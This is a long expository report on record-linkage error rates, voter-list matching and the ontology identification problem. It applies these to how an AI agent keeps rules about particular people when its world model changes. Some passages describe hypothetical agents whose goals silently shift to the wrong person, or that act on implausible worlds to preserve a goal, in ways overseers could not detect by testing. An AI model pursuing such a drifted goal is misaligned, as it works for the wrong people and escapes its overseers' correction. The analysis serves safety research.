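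Multiplying the ratios to get 0.45 assumes that two different people who share a name are no more likely than others to share a birth year. This is probably false, because names go in and out of fashion. The resulting error can be large. In *One Person, One Vote*, Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020) estimated how many Americans voted twice in 2012. An older method gave about 200,000, roughly ten times their estimate, mostly because it ignored the changing popularity of first names. If Chen's namesakes were twice as likely to share his birth year as the table assumes, the probability would fall from 0.45 to 0.29, which would not change either of the assistant's decisions.

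The prior odds matter more. Newcombe and colleagues warned that false links grow in proportion to the size of the file. If the contact list were a hundred times longer and the prior odds were 1 to 1,000,000, the same evidence would give a match probability of 0.008, and the assistant should treat the new entry as a stranger's under both rules.

### Chains of links

As Kamat and Gutman (2024) explain in *Analysis of Linked Files*, Fellegi and Sunter's original model decides each pair of records independently, so its decisions may conflict. It may link *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* but keep *a* and *c* apart, which is impossible if each record belongs to exactly one group. The usual repair, transitive closure, puts all records connected by any path of links into one group.

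Transitive closure, which merges all records connected by a chain of links, lets one bad link join people who have nothing in common. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026) gives an example with three records for restaurants called Sakura Sushi. The matcher never compares the first record with the third, but it links each to the second, so a restaurant in Portland is merged with one in Seattle. In a large file, common values can create enough of these links to make the results useless. Transitive closure cut the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both false and missed links, from 0.540 to 0.000 on one test dataset and from 0.667 to 0.002 on another. If an agent's records collapsed like that, anyone in the merged group could use a permission attached to it.

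Stricter grouping rules prevent such chains. One method in *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (2026) limits how dissimilar any two records in a group may be. *Entity Resolution in Practice* describes another, in which the software compares up to three typical records from each of two groups and blocks the merge if any pair doesn't match. It also warns that a common alternative, which requires every record to match the centre of its group, merges too little. Merging too little would make an agent's permissions safer but its protections weaker.

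A more thorough answer is to give a probability to each partition, meaning each way of dividing all the records among people. Take Chen's staff record *c*, Kumar's shareholder record *k* and a message *m* signed "Alex". A pairwise matcher might give 0.6 to the match between *m* and *c* and 0.6 to the match between *m* and *k*. Both figures can't be right if Chen and Kumar are almost certainly different people, because the message has only one author. Three records have five possible partitions, and their probabilities must add up to 1. They might be as follows.

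| Partition | Probability |
|---|---|
| {*c*, *m*}, {*k*} | 0.48 |
| {*k*, *m*}, {*c*} | 0.40 |
| {*c*}, {*k*}, {*m*} | 0.11 |
| {*c*, *k*, *m*} | 0.01 |
| {*c*, *k*}, {*m*} | 0.00 |

The probability that two records match is the total probability of the partitions that put them together. The message is Chen's with probability 0.48 + 0.01 = 0.49, and Kumar's with probability 0.40 + 0.01 = 0.41. With the same thresholds as before, the assistant should refuse a payment that the message approves, because 0.49 is below 0.95. It should also keep launch news from the sender, because 0.41 is above 0.05.

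Listing every partition soon becomes impossible, since five records have 52 partitions and ten have 115,975. *A Bayesian Approach to Graphical Record Linkage and De-duplication* (2013) therefore draws a large random sample of possible linkages, in which more likely ones appear more often, and counts how often each pair of records is linked. It then condenses the sample into one linkage, because most database users want a single answer. An agent with permissions and protections shouldn't take that last step. The most probable partition in the table assigns the message to Chen, so an agent that kept only that one would pay on a 49% chance and send the launch news to someone who may well be Kumar.

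### Estimating false links and their effects

The statisticians' case depends on knowing how often links are wrong. In *False Discovery Estimation in Record Linkage*, Robach, Hof and van de Wiel (2025) estimate this rate by adding invented records that resemble the real ones to one of the two files, then running the matcher as usual. An invented record belongs to nobody, so every link to one is false. If they add 1,000 invented records to a file of 10,000 real ones and the matcher links 20 of the invented records, about 200 of the real records probably have false links too. If the matcher linked 4,000 real records in all, about 5% of those links are wrong.

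The usual alternative is to estimate the error rate from the matcher's own probabilities, but Robach and colleagues report that this tends to underestimate it. They applied their method to a Dutch birth registry. Many earlier studies had linked siblings in the registry to study risks such as premature birth, but no one had confirmed that the links were reliable.

False links usually make real effects look smaller. *Causal Secondary Analysis of Linked Data in the Presence of Mismatch Error* (Slawski, 2025) studies cases in which the analysts of a linked file did not make the links. In the simplest case, if a share α of the links is false and the errors are random, the average estimate is (1 − α) times the true effect. A drug that lowers blood pressure by 10 points would seem to lower it by 9 if one link in ten were false. The bias can take other forms depending on which variables are in the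 file with the false links, and even a small share of false links can then make it large.

A stricter threshold removes false links, but *Causal Record Linkage* (Robach, Hof and colleagues, 2026) shows that the remaining links tend to belong to people with distinctive details. The linked sample then no longer represents the population.

How much an error matters also depends on what the analyst does with the link. Denz, Meiszl and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Record-Linkage Errors in Covid-19 Vaccine-Safety Analyses*, simulated 770,000 people 2,000 times. They assumed that certain vaccines multiplied the risk of heart inflammation by 3.24 for 21 days, then deleted some people's vaccination records to imitate missed matches. A standard method that compares vaccinated with unvaccinated people underestimated the risk because it counted some vaccinated people as unvaccinated. A second method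 looks only at people who fell ill and compares the days after each person's vaccination with the rest of that person's time. Its estimates stayed unbiased even with many errors. This difference supports setting thresholds according to how the links will be used.

### Who bears the errors

An error rate for a whole file can hide large differences between groups. In Newcombe's marriage file, nearly 80% of the pairs of family names were unique after phonetic coding, but one pair of East Indian names, which families customarily passed from father to son and from mother to daughter, occurred in about 100 marriages. Newcombe and colleagues knew that ambiguous links were more common in some minority groups, but they held that losing so little data could not cause bias, which is true only if the losses are spread evenly.

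Kamat and Gutman distinguish two qualities of an identifying detail such as a name. A detail is reliable if it usually agrees when two records concern the same person, and it discriminates well if it rarely agrees when they don't. Matchers tend to split people whose names clerks spell in several ways, because those names are unreliable, and to merge people who share a common name, because it discriminates poorly. An agent would then be more likely to break protections for the first group and to let strangers use the permissions of the second. Twins can also be wrongly merged, even if their surname is rare. Christen and Schnell (2021) note in *Big Data is not the New Oil* that twins' records may differ only in the first name and so pass for duplicates.

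Calibration doesn't prevent this, because probabilities can be right on average and wrong for a group. Suppose a matcher gives 1,000 pairs of records a probability of 0.96, and 960 of them are true matches. If 900 pairs come from the majority and 891 of those are true matches, only 69 of the minority's 100 pairs are. The assistant's threshold of 0.95 would let the records in every pair share a permission, even though 31% of the minority's pairs join two different people. The right remedy is to estimate probabilities separately for each group, but that takes checked examples from every group, and small groups have few.

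When an institution refuses people whose records don't match, uneven matching errors become a matter of rights. Binette and Steorts describe a law in the US state of Georgia that required a voter's registration to match other official records exactly, so a typing error could put the registration on hold. They cite 2018 research by Enamorado that found the law could mostly affect non-white voters. Georgia changed the law slightly in 2019.

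### The Crosscheck voter lists

The Interstate Crosscheck Program shared voter rolls among a group of US states to find people registered in more than one of them. It flagged two registrations as a possible duplicate if they had the same first name, last name and date of birth. It recommended cancelling the earlier registration if the last four digits of the Social Security numbers also matched and the middle names were consistent. Indiana required less evidence, and told its officials to cancel an Indiana registration if it was the earlier of two with the same name and date of birth.

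Goel and colleagues obtained the 100,140 pairs of voter registrations that Crosscheck had sent to Iowa before the 2012 election. In 65% of the pairs, at least one social security number was missing, so they couldn't tell whether both registrations belonged to one person. In the other 34,900, they took matching digits to mean one person, since only one in 10,000 pairs of different people would match by chance. About a quarter of these pairs turned out to belong to two people. They then looked up which registrations had been used to vote.

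| Registrations used to vote in 2012 | Pairs that are one person | Pairs that are two people |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 7 | 1,476 |
| Only the earlier | 2,542 | 1,678 |
| Only the later, or order unknown | 9,430 | 2,581 |
| Neither | 14,008 | 3,178 |

In 2012, cancelling the earlier registration of each person in the middle column could have prevented 7 double votes and impeded 2,542 legitimate ones. That is 363 legitimate votes for each double vote, which the study reports as more than 300. The figures for 2014 are 9 and 2,018, a ratio of 224 to 1. The pairs aren't a random sample, and double voting may be rarer among them than elsewhere. But even if double voting were ten times as common as it was in these pairs, the 2012 ratio would be about 36 to 1.

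Every pair in that column was probably a correct link, so these ratios don't come from false matches. The harm came from the next step, when officials assumed that the earlier registration was the disused one. That assumption can fail because people sometimes move back to a state where they registered long ago, and because some states record the date a registration last changed instead of the date it began. In this report's terms, a correct merge kept the wrong label, and the voter's permission to vote was attached to the label that officials would drop.

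Indiana's rule also produces false merges. If officials had applied it to all 34,900 pairs, they would also have cancelled the earlier registration in every pair that belonged to two different people, and 3,154 of those registrations (1,476 + 1,678) were used to vote. In total, the rule would have impeded 5,696 legitimate votes and prevented 7 double votes, a ratio of about 814 to 1.

The study can be used to support the statisticians' view. An official who multiplied the probability of each error by its harm would not have cancelled any registration without first asking the voter, unless a double vote was hundreds of times worse than a lost one. But someone has to choose that ratio before the method can recommend anything. Goel and colleagues mention a Democratic legislator for whom one disenfranchised voter was one too many, and a Republican official who said the same about one case of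 fraud. When an agent works for several people, they may disagree about the ratio too.

### Links that outlive their purpose

The more practical objection is that the people who make a link often can't know how it will be used. Christen and Schnell note that governments and businesses collect most population data for administration, and that researchers who later use the data seldom know how it was processed. The 0.7% of false links in Newcombe's file did little harm to statistics about families. If an agent used the same file to decide who may see a child's medical records, each false link could expose one family's records to another. A magazine publisher's threshold of 0.70 would be dangerously low for payments. If a database stores only the link, later users can't see which threshold produced it.

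One answer is to store the evidence instead of the conclusion. If the assistant's contact list kept the ratio of 8,276 for the new "Alex Chen" entry, a later user could combine it with different prior odds and weigh the possible errors differently. Storing only the probability of 0.45 would be less useful, because that figure includes the prior odds for one particular list. Even the ratio would be misleading in a community where the name is much more common than in the population from which the assistant estimated the figure of 0.001.

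The complaint that nobody knows the true error rates is harder to answer. Denz and colleagues looked for real rates to put into their simulation and found none. Tepping relied on reviewers' judgements of which records matched, and planned a deeper check that never took place. Records of what people did can also be wrong. Goel and colleagues describe a North Carolina politician who appeared to have voted in two states in 2004, because his mother had signed the poll book beside his old registration instead of her own. They calculate that if officials wrongly marked 1.3% of registrations as used, those errors alone could explain nearly all the country's apparent double votes.

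Planting invented records measures an agent's false links, which are the main danger to permissions, but not its missed matches, which are the main danger to protections. Robach and colleagues consider missed matches harder to estimate. The way matching software saves time also favours permissions over protections. Comparing two files of 100,000 records takes ten billion comparisons, so software normally sorts records into blocks, for instance by the sound of the surname, and compares only those in the same block. Fellegi and Sunter show that this reduces false links and increases missed matches, because the software treats every pair it skips as two people. In Newcombe's study, misspellings that changed the phonetic code affected 1.6% of true pairs, and these made up nearly all of the matches that the computer missed.

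A protection that should apply at a probability of 0.05 can't work if the software never calculates the probability. But an agent usually has few people to protect, and it can find them without comparing everyone with everyone. The assistant can check all 10,000 of its contacts against Kumar's records with 10,000 comparisons for each record, without any blocks, and it can repeat the check whenever it is about to send the launch news.

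## The view that goals must be translated when the agent's model of the world changes

A matcher can only sort records into the kinds of entity that the agent's model contains. Suppose the assistant has sorted every record about its suppliers correctly, and the director has told it to pay Ash Ltd no more than $10,000 a month. The assistant then learns a better model of payments that contains only bank accounts and the people who control them, not companies. Three accounts receive money for Ash, and the woman who controls one of them also controls one of Birch's accounts. Nothing in the new model represents Ash Ltd, so the limit no longer refers to anything in it, even though the records were sorted correctly.

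Researchers in agent foundations, who study idealised agents mathematically to make AI safe, treat translating a goal as a separate problem from matching. The director's goal uses the agent's old ontology, the set of things and states in its model of the world. When the ontology changes, someone or something has to translate the goal into the new ontology. Ontology identification is the problem of keeping the goal directed at the same things through that change.

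In a philosophy thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) called this a problem for the future, because programmers could still step in by hand whenever an agent's model of the world changed. That is less reassuring for an agent built on a language model, because when a company upgrades the language model, the director's rules may stay in a file word for word while a different system works out what they refer to.

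### The diamond maximiser

The standard example is an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Researchers chose diamond because it is easy to define in a model made of atoms, as carbon atoms that are each bound to four others. The programmers therefore write the machine's utility function, the rule that scores how desirable each possible state is, to count such atoms. The machine then learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. If its new model contains only these particles, the function has no carbon atoms to count, whatever the machine does.

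The repair is obvious to a chemist, because a carbon atom is an atom whose nucleus has six protons. Researchers call this step utility rebinding, and they have no general rule for it. Pärnpuu reports that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks a machine without such a rule might decide that the world is still made of indivisible atoms and that something is feeding it an illusion of smaller particles. If its utility function assigns the same utility to every world without indivisible atoms, nothing it does in those worlds affects that utility, so it chooses its actions for the unlikely worlds in which its goal still makes sense.

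An ordinary assistant would fail in a more mundane way. If it can't find Kumar in its new model, it also finds no protection for Kumar, so it sends the launch news.

Rebinding also raises questions that couldn't come up under the old model. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but has two extra neutrons. The old model didn't distinguish the two, so the old goal doesn't settle whether carbon-14 diamond counts. Deciding whether it does is partly a value judgement, as is deciding what to do when one protected person turns out to have two successors.

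A goal about diamond is in one respect easier to translate than a goal about a particular person, because any diamond will do. The machine only has to recognise diamond in its new model, whereas an agent told to help Ann has to recognise people and then work out which one is Ann.

### De Blanc's method

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a way to translate a utility function automatically when an agent's model of the world changes. He also considered avoiding translation by defining the goal over the agent's sensor readings, since the sensors stay the same when the model changes. He rejected this because people who build agents want changes in the world, and sensor readings are only a proxy for those. For example, an agent whose goal was for its camera to show Ann smiling might hold a photograph of her up to the lens.

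His method covers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent gets a sensor reading. The probability of each new state depends only on the previous state and the action, and that of each reading depends only on the current state. A matrix *F*ˣ holds the transition probabilities for each action *x*, and a single matrix *A* holds the reading probabilities. The old model *O*0 and the new model *O*1 have the same actions and readings and differ only in their states.

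The agent has a utility function *U* on the old states. To find the utility of a new state, it uses a map φ that matches each new state to an old state, or to several old states with a probability for each. If φ sends a new state to old state *a* with probability 0.7 and to old state *b* with probability 0.3, the new state's utility is 0.7*U*(*a*) + 0.3*U*(*b*). The translated utility function is *U*∘φ, which means applying φ first and then *U*.

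De Blanc sets three requirements for φ:

- it depends only on the structure of the two models, and not on how anyone has labelled their states;
- if the two models have exactly the same structure, φ matches them exactly;
- if they have nearly the same structure, φ comes close to an exact match.

The last of these does most of the work, because two good models of the same world should resemble each other.

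To measure the resemblance, de Blanc adds a second map ψ from old states to new ones and asks how well each model can imitate the other. The agent takes a new state, translates it into the old model with φ, works out there what action *x* would do, and translates the result back with ψ. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the opposite direction, and the two models should also agree about the sensor readings. The method chooses the φ and ψ that minimise

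Σₓ [*D*(*F*1ˣ ‖ ψ*F*0ˣφ) + *D*(*F*0ˣ ‖ φ*F*1ˣψ)] + *D*(*A*1 ‖ *A*0φ) + *D*(*A*0 ‖ *A*1ψ).

Here *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another, added up over all the states. For distributions *p* and *q* it is the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over the possible outcomes. It is zero if they are the same and infinite if *q* rules out something that *p* allows. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in each of the two sensor terms, which makes the matrices impossible to multiply. This version follows de Blanc's description in words.)

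He tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. A program searched for the best maps by starting from random ones and improving them in small steps. The best result from ten runs is below, with a last row added to show a different goal.

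| New cell | 1 (left end) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (right end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell it corresponds to | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about half each | 3 | 4 (right end) |
| Utility if the goal was the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the goal had been old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The goal at the right end survives intact because the agent can sense when it has reached that end. A map that sent the right end anywhere else would get the sensor readings wrong. The middle cells all look alike, and the agent can tell them apart only by how its moves take it from them to the ends, so a goal in the middle is spread over two cells.

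De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. But it is precise enough to show what a translation based on structure would do to a goal about a particular person.

### One person becomes two, or two become one

De Blanc doesn't discuss individual people. The examples that follow extend his method to them and are not his.

Suppose the director wants a report to reach Alex Chen. The assistant's old model has two states: Chen has the report, or nobody does. The assistant then learns that the company employs two people called Alex Chen, with different email addresses, so its new model has a separate state for each Chen having the report. The delivery receipt reads "Alex Chen" in both cases. The best map sends both new states to the old state "Chen has the report", since any other map would predict the wrong receipt. Both new states therefore have full utility, and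 the assistant treats its goal as met as soon as either Chen has the report, even the wrong Chen.

In effect, the method has copied the goal to both people. De Blanc's criterion compares only the two models and doesn't use the utility function, so the method would copy a permission just as it would a protection, even though copying is cautious only for a protection.

The opposite discovery, that two people are one, can mix two rules. In the earlier example, the director gave conflicting rules for Chen and Morgan, who turned out to be the same man. Suppose the old model assigns a utility of 1 to a payment approved by Chen, −1 to one approved by Morgan, and 0 to not paying. The new model has only one state for a payment that this man approved. If he signs 80% of his approvals "Chen" and the rest "Morgan", and each signature is independent of the last, the best map sends the new state to the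 two old ones in the same proportion. The new state's utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, so the assistant pays. If he signed mostly as Morgan, the utility would be negative and the assistant would refuse.

No director would want payments to depend on which surname a man prefers. The assistant has averaged two contradictory instructions about one person. It is sure who approved the payment, even though the 0.8 and 0.2 look like a matcher's probabilities.

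### Two people who can change places

The requirement that labels not matter causes a subtler failure. Suppose an agent wants Ann to smile, and Ann is in a room with Ben. The agent can see only how many of them are smiling. It can wait, which changes nothing, or tell a joke, which gives each person who isn't smiling a ½ chance of starting to smile.

| State | Sensor reading | Utility if the goal stays with Ann | Utility if it passes to Ben |
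|---|---|---|---|
| Neither smiles | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Ann smiles | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only Ben smiles | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both smile | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The agent now replaces this model with one learned from scratch. The new model has the same four states and the same probabilities, but its states have no names. One map sends every state to its true counterpart. Another swaps "only Ann smiles" and "only Ben smiles". The swap changes no transition or reading, so both maps score zero, the best possible score. Names could break the tie, but the method ignores them by design. A search from a random starting point is equally likely to end at either map, so the goal may pass from Ann to Ben.

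At first this makes no difference, because an agent that can't tell Ann's smile from Ben's tells the same jokes whichever of them it wants to smile. The loss shows only when the agent gains a sensor or action that distinguishes them, such as a camera that recognises faces or a way to send one of them a present. The agent may then work for Ben instead of Ann, and people could not have discovered this by testing it earlier. De Blanc leaves the addition of new sensors and actions as an open problem.

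The odds of keeping Ann's goal with Ann get worse as the number of interchangeable people grows. With ten, there are 10! = 3,628,800 equally good maps, and only a tenth of them keep the goal with her.

A slight difference between two people can make matters worse. Suppose the old model estimated that a joke makes Ann smile 50% of the time and Ben 51%, and better data show that the figures are the other way round. The map that swaps Ann and Ben now fits perfectly and the correct map doesn't. Even with a flawless search, the method therefore moves the agent's goal to the wrong person, although the agent's beliefs about both people have improved.

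Goals that treat everyone alike don't have this problem. If the agent wanted as many smiles as possible, the four states would have utilities of 0, 1, 1 and 2, and exchanging the middle two would change nothing. A method that perfectly preserves a group's total welfare may therefore still fail to preserve a promise to one member.

Someone who favours translation could answer that real agents can also use faces, names and staff numbers. If the sensors report Ann's staff number in both models, swapping her with Ben changes the readings, so the wrong map scores worse. This is a good answer, but it relies on the kind of evidence that a matcher uses. The agent can learn what a person is from the structure of the models, but it still needs records to find out which person is Ann.

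The swap is also hard for an overseer to notice. Stuart Armstrong listed the ways an ontological crisis (de Blanc's name for the problem) can go wrong, and Pärnpuu reproduces the list. Armstrong gave his highest danger rating to a utility function that has gained a lot of noise, because the change is difficult to detect. The agent that now works for Ben has no noise in its goal and pursues a clear and sensible aim, but for the wrong person.

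### Several problems under one name

Pärnpuu argues that ontology identification is a family of problems, some much easier than others. The middle column gives examples from the thesis, and the last column applies each kind of problem to a rule about an individual.

| Kind of change | Pärnpuu's example | A rule about an individual |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reduction | Heat becomes the motion of molecules | A name becomes a staff number |
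| Multiple realizability | Different brain states can all be pain | One customer appears as several accounts |
| Incommensurability | Newton's concept of mass gives way to Einstein's | A supplier vanishes from a model that has no companies |
| Environmental context | An agent that drives people to work learns how large the universe is | A rule for one office now reaches every branch |
| Social context | What counts as human shifts as people add technology to their bodies | People disagree whether a firm is still the same supplier after a takeover |

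A simple reduction connects the two models with a bridge law, a statement that uses terms from both, such as "a carbon atom is an atom whose nucleus has six protons". Pärnpuu considers the translation straightforward where such a law exists. Multiple realizability is harder because one old category corresponds to many new ones, and the agent may need a theory of why they belong together. Incommensurable models have no logical connection between their concepts, and Pärnpuu doubts that more data alone would help. Changes of context alter the setting in which a concept applies but not the level of detail.

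The division is useful because it shows that many translations are routine. But a bridge law is general and mentions no individuals. A law that defines a person as an organism of a certain kind would let an agent find all the people in its new model, but not identify which of them is Ann. Even the easiest case in the table, in which a name becomes a staff number, requires a list of who has which number.

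Pärnpuu treats "warrantless goals" as a special case outside this scheme. Someone might tell an agent to find their sister when they have no sister. A sensible agent would report that she doesn't exist. De Blanc's method can't produce that response if the old model contains a state in which the agent has found her and stays there. If no new state corresponded even partly to that one, the new model would give zero probability to something the old model allows, and the divergence would be infinite. The method must therefore match some new state, at least partly, to success, so an agent that used it might treat a stranger as the sister.

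### The pointers problem

The problem can arise before the agent's model changes, because the person giving the instruction also has a model of the world. In *The Pointers Problem*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that people's values concern the latent variables in their own models, which are the things they infer rather than observe. For example, a person sees patterns of light, infers trees, cars and other people, and cares about those.

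People also care about how these things really are, not just about their own estimates of them. Wentworth wants other people to be happy, not just to look happy to him. An AI that learned his values by showing him pictures of possible worlds and asking him to rank them could miss this. He would rank a world lower if the pictures showed mass graves, so the AI might conclude that he prefers unreported killings to reported ones.

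What a person cares about may not exist outside their own model of the world. For example, someone might want ghosts to be happy. An AI that adopts this person's model will make bad predictions, but if it uses its own model, which contains no ghosts, the goal has no meaning. The pointers problem is to determine which things in the world, if any, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" should mean.

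Two of Wentworth's examples concern individuals. He may hope that someone who went missing ten years ago lives out a happy life, although he may never learn whether they did. He also values the happiness of people he will never meet or even think about. His behaviour can't reveal these wishes if nothing he does affects those people, and he couldn't correct an AI that misunderstood the wishes. Suppose a mother asks an agent to look after her missing son, and it finds a man who fits her description. If the man isn't her son, she may be just as grateful even though her son gets no help.

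In a comment on the essay, Abram Demski, who had written about the same problem, objects to looking for one general rule that matches things across models. People often discover that something they valued isn't there, and they have views about how to respond. He argues that an AI should learn which responses they would endorse on reflection, because the right translation depends on their preferences. His argument fits the Chen and Morgan case, in which the two models alone don't contain the answer. It doesn't help the agent with the missing son, because the mother clearly wants that man and no other, and the agent doesn't know where he is.

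Wentworth has also described the problem for a single object. In *Pointing to a Flower*, he imagines a simulation of a garden that tracks every molecule, and asks for a program that keeps pointing to one particular flower as it moves, grows, wilts and exchanges most of its molecules, even with similar flowers nearby. The program needs both a definition of "flower" and a way to follow one flower through time.

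### Natural latents

Two models can make the same predictions but represent different things internally. *Nonlinear Representation Learning in Deep Generative Models for Out-of-distribution Generation* (2026) gives an example with models that generate pictures. In one model, the first latent variable changes an object's colour and the second its size. In another, the first changes its shape and the second its horizontal position. If an agent switched from the first model to the second, a rule tied to "the first variable" would apply to shape instead of colour.

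Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a translation is nevertheless certain to exist. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, *X*1 and *X*2, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's variable determines hers, whatever his is. They prove that she has one exactly when her variable meets two conditions:

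- mediation, which means that *X*1 and *X*2 are independent of each other once the variable is known;
- redundancy, which means that either observation alone is enough to work out the variable.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas. Measuring any fair-sized portion of the gas reveals the temperature, and once you know it, the details of one portion give you almost no further information about the details of another some distance away.

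The proof uses the fact that Bob's variable must also satisfy mediation, which means that everything *X*1 and *X*2 have in common passes through it. Each of them alone determines Alice's variable, so her variable is something they have in common, and Bob's must contain it. Redundancy is also necessary. The rules allow Bob to use *X*1 itself as his latent variable, and Alice's variable can then be a function of his only if *X*1 alone determines it. He could equally have used *X*2, so *X*2 alone must determine it too.

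The result also holds approximately. If the mediation condition fails by *a* bits and the redundancy condition by *b* bits, someone who knows Bob's variable has at most *a* + 2*b* bits of uncertainty about Alice's. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. In an example with two batches of 1,000 coin flips, *a* is zero and *b* is about 0.058, so the limit is about 0.12 bits.

An older version of the theory used looser conditions, which *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* describes as relatively easy to test for in data. (The symbol ∃ means "there exists".) That post offered a proof that whenever a variable meets the looser conditions, another meets the strict ones. The forum version of *Natural Latents* reports that the proof had a fatal flaw. In August 2026 Lorell posted a new proof, which the proof checker Lean accepts. It shows that the errors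 grow by a factor of at most 1,771, a bound others soon cut to 96. Even with a factor of 96, the result is informative about a one-bit question, such as which of two people someone is, only if the original errors total less than about a hundredth of a bit.

### Whether the guarantee reaches one person

Wentworth and Lorell's examples are quantities such as temperature and the bias of a die. Whether their theorem also covers a particular person depends mainly on redundancy. The following tests again extend their work.

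In the example of Ann and Ben, suppose the two observations are the number of smiles on Monday and on Tuesday, and the same people smile on both days. The number of people smiling is a natural latent, since either day reveals it and nothing else connects the two readings, but whether Ann is smiling is not. If the four possible states are equally likely, exactly one person is smiling half of the time, and the number then gives no clue whether it is Ann. This leaves an average of half a bit of uncertainty about her smile, so the theorem's limit is 2 × 0.5 = 1 bit. The uncertainty was already 1 bit before anyone looked, so the theorem guarantees nothing about her smile. This agrees with the earlier result from de Blanc's method, in which a goal about the number of smiles survived but a goal about Ann's smile could become one about Ben's.

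Better sensors lower the theorem's limit. Suppose a camera photographs the same person on two days, and that person is equally likely to be Ann or Ben. If each picture identifies the person correctly 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain after one picture, and the limit is 0.94 bits out of 1. At 99% accuracy the limit falls to 0.16 bits, and at 99.9% to about 0.02. So when faces are distinctive and cameras are good, the theorem does apply to individuals, and two agents with very different models of the world would both have something that stands for Ann.

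Wentworth and Lorell point out that pooling evidence can greatly improve such limits. They treat 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500, each of which reveals the bias much better than a single roll. The batches work because all the rolls came from one die. To pool a month's pictures of Ann in the same way, an agent would have to know which pictures are hers, which is the problem it was trying to solve. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide the evidence into separate observations. Dividing it by time and place can work for a gas, but often fails for people, who move around and mix.

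The guarantee does not cover the missing son, because redundancy requires two observations that each reveal who he is, and nobody has observed him for ten years.

The theorem also requires the two models to make exactly the same predictions about both observations, although it tolerates small failures of mediation and redundancy. An agent that discovers a merge or a split usually changes its predictions. When the assistant believed in one Alex Chen, it inferred from an email he sent from the Leeds office at noon that he couldn't be at a meeting in London at half past twelve. Once it knows that there are two, it no longer draws that conclusion. Both models may still agree about other evidence, such as what each man's face looks like, and the theorem can then guarantee that the assistant recognises either of them. It can't determine which of them the director's old rule was about, because the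 old model contained only one Chen.

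## Two views from philosophy on what a name means after confusion or division

The director's old rule may have been about one particular Alex Chen, even though the director didn't know there were two. One tradition in the philosophy of language explains this by holding that a name refers to the person it came from, whatever the speaker believes about that person. Work on personal identity raises the possibility that if one person could divide into two, or two could combine into one, there would be no fact about which of the resulting people the old name refers to. Someone would then have to choose how to treat each of them.

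### Reference through history

Until the 1970s, most philosophers held that a name refers to whoever fits the description, or most of the descriptions, that speakers associate with it. Saul Kripke gave the best-known argument against this in *Naming and Necessity* (1980). The only thing many people know about the logician Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man called Schmidt actually found the proof, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and published it as his own. If the description theory were right, people who say "Gödel" would be talking about Schmidt without knowing it. Kripke thinks they would plainly be talking about Gödel and believing something false about him.

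A description can also be too vague to pick anyone out. Kripke (1979) points out in *A Puzzle About Belief* that many people could describe Richard Feynman and Murray Gell-Mann each only as a leading theoretical physicist. They still use the two names for two different men and can sensibly ask whether Feynman and Gell-Mann are the same person.

Kripke offered what he called a better picture. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, someone first gives a name to a person they can see or describe. Other people pick up the name and pass it on in a chain, and each of them refers to the person who was first given it, even if they have forgotten where they heard the name. Kripke adds that a new speaker must intend to use the name for the same individual as the person they learned it from. Someone who likes the sound of "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark starts a new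 chain.

Suppose Tom wants to leave money to Ann, whom he knows only from her letters. She has written that she is a nurse, lives in Leeds and has three children. She made this up, but it happens to be true of a stranger called Beth. On Kripke's picture, Tom wants to leave his money to Ann, and a lawyer who paid Beth would have made a mistake. If a name instead refers to whoever fits most of the speaker's descriptions, Tom wants to leave it to Beth, who fits all of his except having written the letters. Kripke's answer is surely right, unless Tom's wish is *de dicto* and any nurse in Leeds with three children would do.

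A description theorist could reply that the fourth description matters most. That description picks out Ann, but only because it mentions how the name reached Tom, which is what Kripke thought mattered.

The lawyer may know whom the wish is about and still struggle to find her. If he searches for a nurse in Leeds, he will find Beth, so he would do better to study the postmarks. Gareth Evans, a philosopher who criticised Kripke's picture, held that nobody can think about an individual without being able to tell them apart from all others. On that view, someone who had merely overheard Ann's name could talk about her but couldn't want anything for her. Evans also agreed that learning to use a name is easy. Sainsbury (2025) argues that these two claims are in tension, and that Evans could have become consistent only by changing his views considerably.

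### Names that change their bearer

Evans's main objection, in "The Causal Theory of Names" (1973), is that a name can come to refer to something other than what it first named. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood a report from sailors and applied the name to the island. It now refers to the island, even though the chain of uses leads back to the mainland. *Madagascar revisited* (2014) dates the decisive change to the 16th century and explains why this case differs from Gödel's by distinguishing *de re* from *de dicto* intentions. Sailors could point at the island and intend to refer to that very place, but people who talk about Gödel have no such intention about Schmidt.

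In another of Evans's examples, two mothers name their newborn babies, a nurse accidentally switches the babies, and nobody ever finds out. The man later known as Jack has that name only because a woman gave it to a different baby. Suppose she vowed on the day of the birth to leave Jack her house, and at seventy she writes a will that leaves it to Jack. The vow was about the baby she had just named and the will is about the man she brought up, so whichever man gets the house, either the vow or the will is broken, even though she never changed her mind.

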